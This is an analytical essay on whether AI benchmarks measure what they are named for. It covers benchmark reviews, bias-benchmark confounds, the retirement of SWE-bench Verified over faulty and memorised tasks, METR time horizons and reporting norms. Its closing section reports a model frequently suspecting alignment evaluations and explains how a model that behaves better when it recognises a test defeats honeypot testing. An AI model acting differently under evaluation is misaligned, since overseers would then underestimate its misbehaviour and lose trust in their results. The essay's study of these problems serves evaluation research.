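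A finite test can still be valid. A random sample of 1,000 people from a list of all voters can represent millions. GLUE's creators had no list of everything language understanding involves, so nobody can say how much of it their tasks covered. The critique is therefore strongest when it concerns how benchmark creators choose their tasks.

### What 29 experts found in 445 benchmarks

By 2025, it was a familiar complaint that AI benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named for. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) drew on about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings from the previous ten years. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) then examined how common the problems were. A search of 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts read these and recorded how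 each benchmark defined, sampled and scored the ability it was meant to measure.

| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave a widely agreed definition | about 41% |
| Took its tasks only from sources that were easy to obtain (convenience sampling) | 12.3% |
| Used convenience sampling for part of the benchmark | another 27.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
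| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

Convenience sampling can cause trouble even when the source is a good exam. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model could do well on it and still fail the same problems with larger numbers. The exam didn't need to be designed with this in mind because it was meant for people.

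These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies publish outside conferences.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the ability they want to measure and say what they are leaving out, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole ability. They should explain any reuse of older data, check for contamination, apply statistical tests, and study the mistakes models make. Finally, they should justify the link between the test and the ability.

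Bean and colleagues tried their recommendations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's creators wrote new questions and gave their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips wouldn't count as failures of reasoning. Bean and colleagues judged the benchmark generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. Sorting the errors by cause would help, because a model can fail a word problem by misreading it.

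In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) draw a harsher conclusion from the same review: the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". But the reviewers recorded whether authors had justified their benchmarks, and a benchmark with no justification may still measure the ability it is named for. Checking whether it does requires examining models' scores.

### Do benchmarks with the same name agree?

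In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's check on psychological tests. If bias benchmarks measure bias, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from reasoning benchmarks. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under 11 concepts based on what each benchmark's creators said it measured. They set aside four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four that were too sensitive to the format of the answers.

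They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed fairly consistently. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as they did with one another. Summarization was the only capability whose rankings were distinct from those of the others.

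The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Correlations between two bias benchmarks, or between two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, were often close to zero or negative. A company that picks the least biased model on one benchmark could therefore be picking one of the most biased on another.

Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they used a form of the Rasch model to predict held-out answers, first assuming that both benchmarks measured the same hidden ability, then that each measured a different one. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictions ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

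| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in accuracy from assuming two abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 1.2 percentage points |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 1.1 points |
| Same safety concept | 3.2 points |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 6.2 points |

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Researchers created benchmarks for it because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. The large gain in the last row shows that the method can distinguish two concepts when they differ.

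Like questionnaires, benchmarks can agree just because they share a method. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for gender bias on another. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. In comparisons between benchmarks graded by a language model and those graded in other ways, sharing a concept didn't predict agreement at all.

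Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. A newborn's Apgar score, similarly, is the sum of five signs that need not rise and fall together. But if the problems are unrelated, a benchmark that covers only one of them shouldn't be named for bias as a whole.

### How BBQ can mistake poor reading for bias

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is the clearest example of a benchmark with a misleading name. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the correct answer is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it failed to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer.

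Suppose two models answer 100 such questions. Model A has strong stereotypes but good reading comprehension. It detects the missing information in 95 questions and gives the stereotyped answer in the other five. Model B has no stereotypes but poor reading comprehension. It detects the missing information in 60 questions and picks one of the two people at random in the other 40, so about 20 of its answers match a stereotype.

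| | Model A (biased, careful) | Model B (unbiased, careless) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95 | 60 |
| Stereotyped answers | 5 | 20 |
| Share of wrong answers that are stereotyped | 100% | 50% |

Model A looks better on the first two measures, and only the third shows its bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but people usually report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

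Their data suggest that this is a real problem. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). *BenchMIRT*, a separate analysis by the research institute Ai2, found a similar result. It applied item response theory to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which benchmarks belonged together. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and BBQ aligned much more with reasoning.

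A high safety score can also reflect a lack of knowledge. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and in Ai2's scoring a model does well if it refuses or fails to supply that knowledge. Models with stronger general reasoning therefore tended to get worse safety scores, and a weak model can score well even if it wouldn't refuse to help an attacker.

Knowledge had a similar effect on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark. Models use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the benchmark penalizes differences in their predictions between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about existing inequality may show larger differences and so score worse.

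### When the audit is wrong

Audits of benchmarks can also produce false results. *Auditing the Audit* examined five safety benchmarks by altering their questions. Rewording a question shouldn't change a model's score, but on most tests the score should change if the alteration reverses the right answer. When it tested two small models this way, the paper found five kinds of error in its own procedure.

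CrowS-Pairs is a benchmark that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. One model chose the stereotyped sentence almost every time, but its score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness because the software counted that choice as correct.

In another case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. When a formatting change made the answers harder or easier to read, the score moved even if the model's choices stayed the same. A third error was introduced by a repair, after which the program looked for the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" only among the 50 most likely next words. On most questions it found neither and used a default answer. Rewording then had no effect on the score, so the benchmark could easily be mistaken for a perfectly stable one.

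BBQ shows that even correct numbers can be hard to interpret. The audit swapped the social groups in its questions, which shouldn't change a fair model's answers. One model's score didn't change at all, which could mean that the model was perfectly fair or that the benchmark was broken. The result is weak evidence of fairness because the model got only 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would achieve. A model that always chose the first option would do about as well, and the swap would never change its answers.

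This was a small case study, with 200 questions per benchmark, and it can't show how often audits go wrong. But it gives a good reason for its main recommendation, that auditors publish a log of every error they find, including how the false result looked before they caught it.

Desai and colleagues caught a problem of this kind by comparing their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because the two studies had prompted the models to format their answers differently. They set aside these four format-sensitive benchmarks, which could otherwise have made a formatting problem look like disagreement about what the benchmarks measure.

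### Separating ability from size

Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for hidden abilities. It finds a small number of underlying factors that could explain why people who do well on one test also do well on others. The results are harder to interpret for language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that looks like intelligence may partly measure size.

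Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposed a statistical model that separates the two. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a language model learns in training. In outline:

1. ability = weight × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain
2. adjusted score on a task = the abilities, each weighted by how much the task depends on it, + measurement error.

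The error term absorbs the quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions, so that they don't distort the estimated abilities. The adjustment allows for guessing. If *c* is the score that guessing would give, the adjusted score is based on

log((score − *c*) / (1 − score)).

A score of 75% on questions with two options gives log(0.25/0.25), which is 0. A score of 60% on questions with five options also gives 0. Guessing would score 50% on the first set and 20% on the second, so both scores are halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

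Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was a stand-in for the size of the language models.

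The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because adjusting the scores, rather than adding size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the adjusted scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

In the second test, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how scores depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't account for measurement error.

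But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). The new model won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 flips about 18% of the time. About 70% of the total improvement came from a single task. Separating size, ability and error is sensible, but this test doesn't show that Kearns's version predicts better.

Even if a statistical model predicted well, that wouldn't show that one of its factors should be called "reasoning". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, says that justifying the name also requires expert knowledge of the subject and a theory of the ability, which no purely statistical procedure can provide.

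### Do the scores reflect one general ability?

One reply to the critics is that benchmarks must be measuring something real, because models that do well on one usually do well on others. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after he removed the estimated effect of model size, so size explains only part of the pattern.

This reply weakens one of the findings of Desai and colleagues, who didn't remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. Suppose a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and otherwise have nothing in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The two benchmarks could look almost interchangeable even though each also measures something of its own. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the general factor in future work.

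The reply doesn't justify the names, though. If a "reasoning" score mostly reflects general ability, "general ability" is the better label. Even that label may be wrong, because scores can rise together without a single ability causing it. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, training a model on more data tends to improve many skills at once.

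### Do benchmarks need a construct?

Another reply is that benchmarks are contests, and a contest only has to identify the better competitor. This is close to Moritz Hardt's view that benchmarks mainly produce rankings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new method has to beat the best existing score. Quanta Magazine gives an early example from 1987, when a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI systems couldn't beat much simpler statistical methods. Nobody needed a theory of speech understanding to accept that result, because anyone could compare a transcript with the words spoken.

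A benchmark can rank systems usefully even when its tasks look trivial. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that CIFAR-10 ranks popular image-recognition systems in much the same order as ImageNet does. Researchers could therefore use it to choose promising designs without believing that it measured vision in general.

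Raji and colleagues had answered an early form of this argument by saying that benchmarking should be more like surveying a landscape than winning a contest. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat may require 99%. A model can rank first on a leaderboard and still not be accurate enough for a particular use.

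The contest defence also doesn't cover many of the claims people make from benchmark results. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how people often use GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. It advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what the test covered and whether the two match. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) adds that a wider gap between the test and the claim calls for stronger evidence. A claim that a model can answer textbook algebra questions needs little support beyond its results on such questions, but a claim that it can reason mathematically needs much more.

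A more practical reply is to check whether scores predict something outside the test. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes this as checking whether an evaluation matches a known standard or predicts real-world outcomes. If a coding benchmark reliably predicted how often programmers accept a model's changes, a software company could use it to choose a model without defining coding ability.

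This is the best defence for anyone who has to choose a model for a particular job, but few benchmarks have the evidence to support it. Only 31.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Good scores also don't always carry over to real use. Kearns cites a medical study, also led by Bean, which found that language models' clinical knowledge did not translate to their interactions with people.

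For the most dangerous abilities, there may be no real-world outcomes to check a benchmark against. A hospital can compare a model's exam results with patient outcomes, but nobody can wait for a series of biological attacks to find out whether a benchmark predicted which models would help the attackers.

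## How have AI developers and evaluators responded so far?

AI developers have answered many of these criticisms by building new benchmarks and occasionally by abandoning old ones. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and told other developers to stop using 18 months later.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself made to fix problems with an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. The original, released in 2023, works much like SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, check that its change solves the problem and that it hasn't broken anything else.

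OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, which treats the ability to do software engineering without help as a sign that a model could act autonomously. But some of the tasks were practically impossible, so a model's score could be too low and lead OpenAI to underestimate this risk. One task required a warning message in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

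OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% to 33.2%. Dropping hard tasks doesn't fully explain the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. We would expect this if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

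The benchmark soon became standard in model announcements. Ganhotra recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic featured it in their headline results and that the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use. In a survey of 100 corporate heads of technology, external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The score was a narrow basis for such decisions, since OpenAI's reviewers had estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

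By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. One task's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Another task described a single bug, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

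The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be passed without inside knowledge, a perfect model without that knowledge would score 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

There is strong evidence that some models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had this option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details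 of the description. These results don't show how many points seeing the answers added to the models' scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still runs 484 of the tasks.

### Did the successors answer the critique?

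OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. Five months later, OpenAI found in an audit that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew that recommendation too. SWE-Bench Pro had kept its predecessor's basic design, with public tasks based on past code changes and graded by automatic tests, so the switch mostly postponed the same problems.

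Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, changed the design more. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, measures whether the programmers who maintain a project would accept the model's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with a list of criteria such as code quality and style, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero.

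Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports that it draws on 55% more projects than the original FrontierCode and has 43% more essential criteria. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding problems in those changes. This should also make remembering the original fix less useful to a model.

FrontierCode 2.0 defines what it is meant to measure more clearly than SWE-bench did, and its criteria are written by maintainers who know the code. But it deliberately tests for some requirements that the instructions leave out, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for rejecting SWE-bench tasks. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough solution fixes both. The difference is that a competent programmer could infer this requirement from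 the code but could not guess an arbitrary function name. Many requirements fall between these cases, so the score depends on the maintainers' judgment of what is obvious.

Cognition also sells models that compete on its benchmark. Its SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on the interim version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, so the company published a result that made its product look worse. Four weeks later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) announced a successor that scored 41.3% on FrontierCode, up from 24.1% for SWE-2. SWE-2.1 also scored 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, another coding benchmark, up from 24.2%, so Cognition hadn't simply trained it on the answers to FrontierCode.

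A rival model, Kimi K3.1, beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench with 59.7% but scored only 19.9% on FrontierCode 2.0. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the two benchmarks measure different skills or Cognition prepared its model better for the kind of task it prefers to test.

Anthropic cited FrontierCode 2.0 13 days after the benchmark's release, reporting a score of 49.1% when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Small leads on the benchmark call for caution, because Cognition's reported score for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 45.5% in October to 47.3% in November, a difference as large as Fable's lead over the later score. Epoch AI hasn't endorsed the earlier version of the benchmark, which its *FrontierCode 1.1* labels "Not enough info".

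### Measuring models in human time

A score of 45% is hard to interpret in practical terms, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

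METR gives the same tasks to people and models, then fits a curve much like the Rasch model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model should complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours.

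This formula uses human time as a measure of difficulty, which raises the same question about equal units as a psychological test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty depends on time, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons between two minutes and half an hour may reflect the units rather than faster progress.

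METR has also had trouble finding enough long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train on similar problems, even unintentionally. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

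In a review of its own method, METR (2026) tried several other reasonable analyses.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | leading models fall by perhaps 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |

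Counting more attempts as successes lowers the horizon because it removes failures on easy tasks. This makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The drop when public tasks are excluded looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit Opus 4.6, which does well on similar problems elsewhere.

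The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length could change the doubling time, as might happen if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

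METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR added harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

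METR also tried tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks cover abilities that automatic grading misses, but the results depend on the judges' opinions.

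### From test tasks to paid work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, businesspeople and journalists share METR's chart of time horizons. METR warns against the common reading of time horizons as a forecast of which jobs AI can take over. Its human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Models do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

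Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. But METR's own warnings would lead us to expect a large gap.

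The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

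This is much closer to the claim that AI can do people's jobs, but the share of projects a model completes can differ from the share of work it does. A model that completes four $50 projects and fails six $1,000 ones scores 40% but has done only about 3% of the work by price. Freelance projects are also easier to separate from the rest of a company's activities than most employees' work is. In addition, someone has to judge whether a design or a report is good enough.

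### What model releases report

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Developers now often describe some of their test conditions. For example, Cognition added notes on its methods to the announcement of SWE-2.1.

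Companies' announcements now also include contamination checks, but mainly as footnotes to scores they still report, as with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Margins of error are less common. Cognition's main tables for FrontierCode 2.0 and SWE-2.1 give a single figure for each model. METR, by contrast, publishes confidence intervals that account for both the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts.

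Some companies also report results from tests that nobody else can check. Ganhotra gives two examples besides OpenAI's internal coding benchmark. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with those of its own previous model. In May 2026 the coding company Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

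Academic conferences ask for more, but they don't always insist on it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars, though they can answer "no" if they give a reason. Company announcements don't go through this process.

Official guidance is also mostly voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for choosing and running automated benchmark tests of language models and reporting the results. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make their evaluations of the most serious risks valid and reproducible.

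The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations. METR adopted it in January 2026, along with a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR couldn't re-estimate all 33, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the models. AI evaluators can therefore lose the chance to check an old result, as brain-imaging researchers did when laboratories didn't keep their scans.

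### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes a stricter norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a leaderboard would have to report how people reviewed the tasks, what the tests require beyond the instructions, what checks they ran for leaked answers, and how uncertain the scores are. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for those alone. The same rules would apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

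The second score could change how buyers see two apparently equal models. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 82 of them faulty, and two models each pass 400.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks passed, out of 418 | 380 | 350 |
| Faulty tasks passed, out of 82 | 20 | 50 |
| Overall score | 80% | 80% |
| Score on sound tasks | 91% | 84% |

Model A is better at the sound tasks, and Model B's success on the faulty ones is a reason to check whether it had seen the answers. Outsiders can do this calculation only if they know which tasks are faulty. OpenAI published all its reviewers' annotations in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either of its 2026 audits.

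Someone would need to enforce the proposal. Medical journal editors could refuse papers without confidence intervals, but AI companies can publish results on their own websites without an editor's approval. Large customers could demand an audit trail before they buy, and independent evaluators could refuse to list benchmarks without one. Epoch AI does a milder version of this by publishing scores with warning labels.

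### Why developers keep using benchmarks

OpenAI still wants to measure coding ability because its safety policy depends on tracking it. It also maintains that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress at first. That is plausible, because faulty tasks and a few memorized answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores from 33% to 75%. As an alternative, OpenAI prefers to have experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, as in its GDPval benchmark, but it describes this approach as "resource-intensive".

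In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) sees a more basic obstacle. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," he writes. In his view, developers know how to raise a score on an existing benchmark, but they have no comparable method for creating a meaningful one.

A rough measurement can also change someone's mind. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours only weeks later, she didn't take the number literally but still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. This is a good reason to use benchmarks to notice large changes, but it doesn't justify advertising a lead of one or two points.

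### Rejection, absorption or domestication?

The signs that distinguished the responses of other fields mostly point to domestication.

| Sign | AI evaluation in late 2026 | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | Hardt's new book discusses the failures at length but defends benchmarks as a way to rank models | domesticate |
| Software | evaluation programs can calculate margins of error, but developers can leave them out of announcements | domesticate |
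| Conferences | NeurIPS asks for error bars or a reason for omitting them | domesticate |
| Older results | METR recalculated many of its estimates, while most published benchmark scores stand | absorb at METR, domesticate elsewhere |

Developers' responses also depend on the criticism. They have done the most about faulty tasks. OpenAI gave up a benchmark it had helped to create, and Cognition had maintainers write new criteria instead of relying on a project's old tests. Developers have mostly responded to criticism about contamination by acknowledging it in a footnote while still reporting the score in the table.

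AI developers and evaluators have had a mixed response to the criticism that benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named for. FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index replace a vague ability with a question that a maintainer or a client might ask. But companies still use coding scores to promote their models as ready for much broader work. Companies that use undisclosed internal benchmarks come closest to rejecting the criticism, because they publish only the score and critics can't examine the benchmark.

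## How far does the history carry over to AI evaluation?

AI developers have so far mostly absorbed criticism of their benchmarks without changing their basic practices, but this dispute is much younger than the one over significance testing. The factors that distinguished the earlier cases from one another suggest different outcomes for two complaints: that scores are noisy and many tasks are faulty, and that benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are named for.

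| Factor | Noise and faulty tasks | Construct validity |
|---|---|---|
| Usable substitute | yes, free software and cheap AI audits | for some narrow jobs, but not for "reasoning" or "safety" |
| Cost to past results | low, because large gains survive | high, because many past claims depend on the broad names |
| Public demonstration | easy | hard |
| Control | a few companies, with no editor above them | the same companies and thousands of academics |
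| Outside users | buyers, who can live with a rough ranking | regulators and safety teams, who need to know what a score means |
| Critics right? | yes | mostly |

### Three predictions

Developers will probably start reporting margins of error, first in evaluation software and last in their own announcements. A company whose model leads by one point benefits from leaving out a three-point margin of error, much as web experimenters benefit from stopping at the first significant result. This prediction is wrong if, at the end of 2028, most leading developers still advertise leads smaller than the margin of error without mentioning the margin.

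AI developers will probably treat faulty benchmark tasks the way brain imaging researchers treated faulty methods, fixing them for new work and leaving most old results uncorrected. SWE-Bench Pro allows an early test of this prediction, because OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark in July 2026. If developers still include the unrepaired benchmark in their headline results a year later, that will count against the prediction. If they have dropped it, that will be only weak support, since they may have done so because the best models all score near the maximum.

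For construct validity, the history suggests more domestication. Developers will add warnings and give some benchmarks narrower names, but they will keep treating the scores as evidence of general abilities. This prediction will be wrong if leading developers withdraw broad claims about older models because nobody validated the benchmarks behind them. Scores for narrow jobs may be an exception, because a company can check whether they predict results in its own work.

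Repeating Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles would test much of this. If a usable substitute matters as much as it seemed to in other fields, the share of articles with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty (16.0% in the original review) should rise much more than the share with evidence of validity (53.4%). If the share with evidence of validity rose much more instead, the earlier cases would be a poor guide to AI evaluation.

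### When the model notices the test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas a brain scan stays the same when someone uses it to check software. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. Many of them use honeypots, which are made-up situations that give the model a chance to misbehave, and rely on the assumption that it will act as it would in real use.

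That assumption is now doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. If it were just as suspicious in its ordinary work, the suspicion would give it no reason to behave better in tests. The problem arises when it is more suspicious in tests than in ordinary work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 96% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 6%. Running a hundred times as many tests would make that estimate very precise but bring it no closer to 30%.

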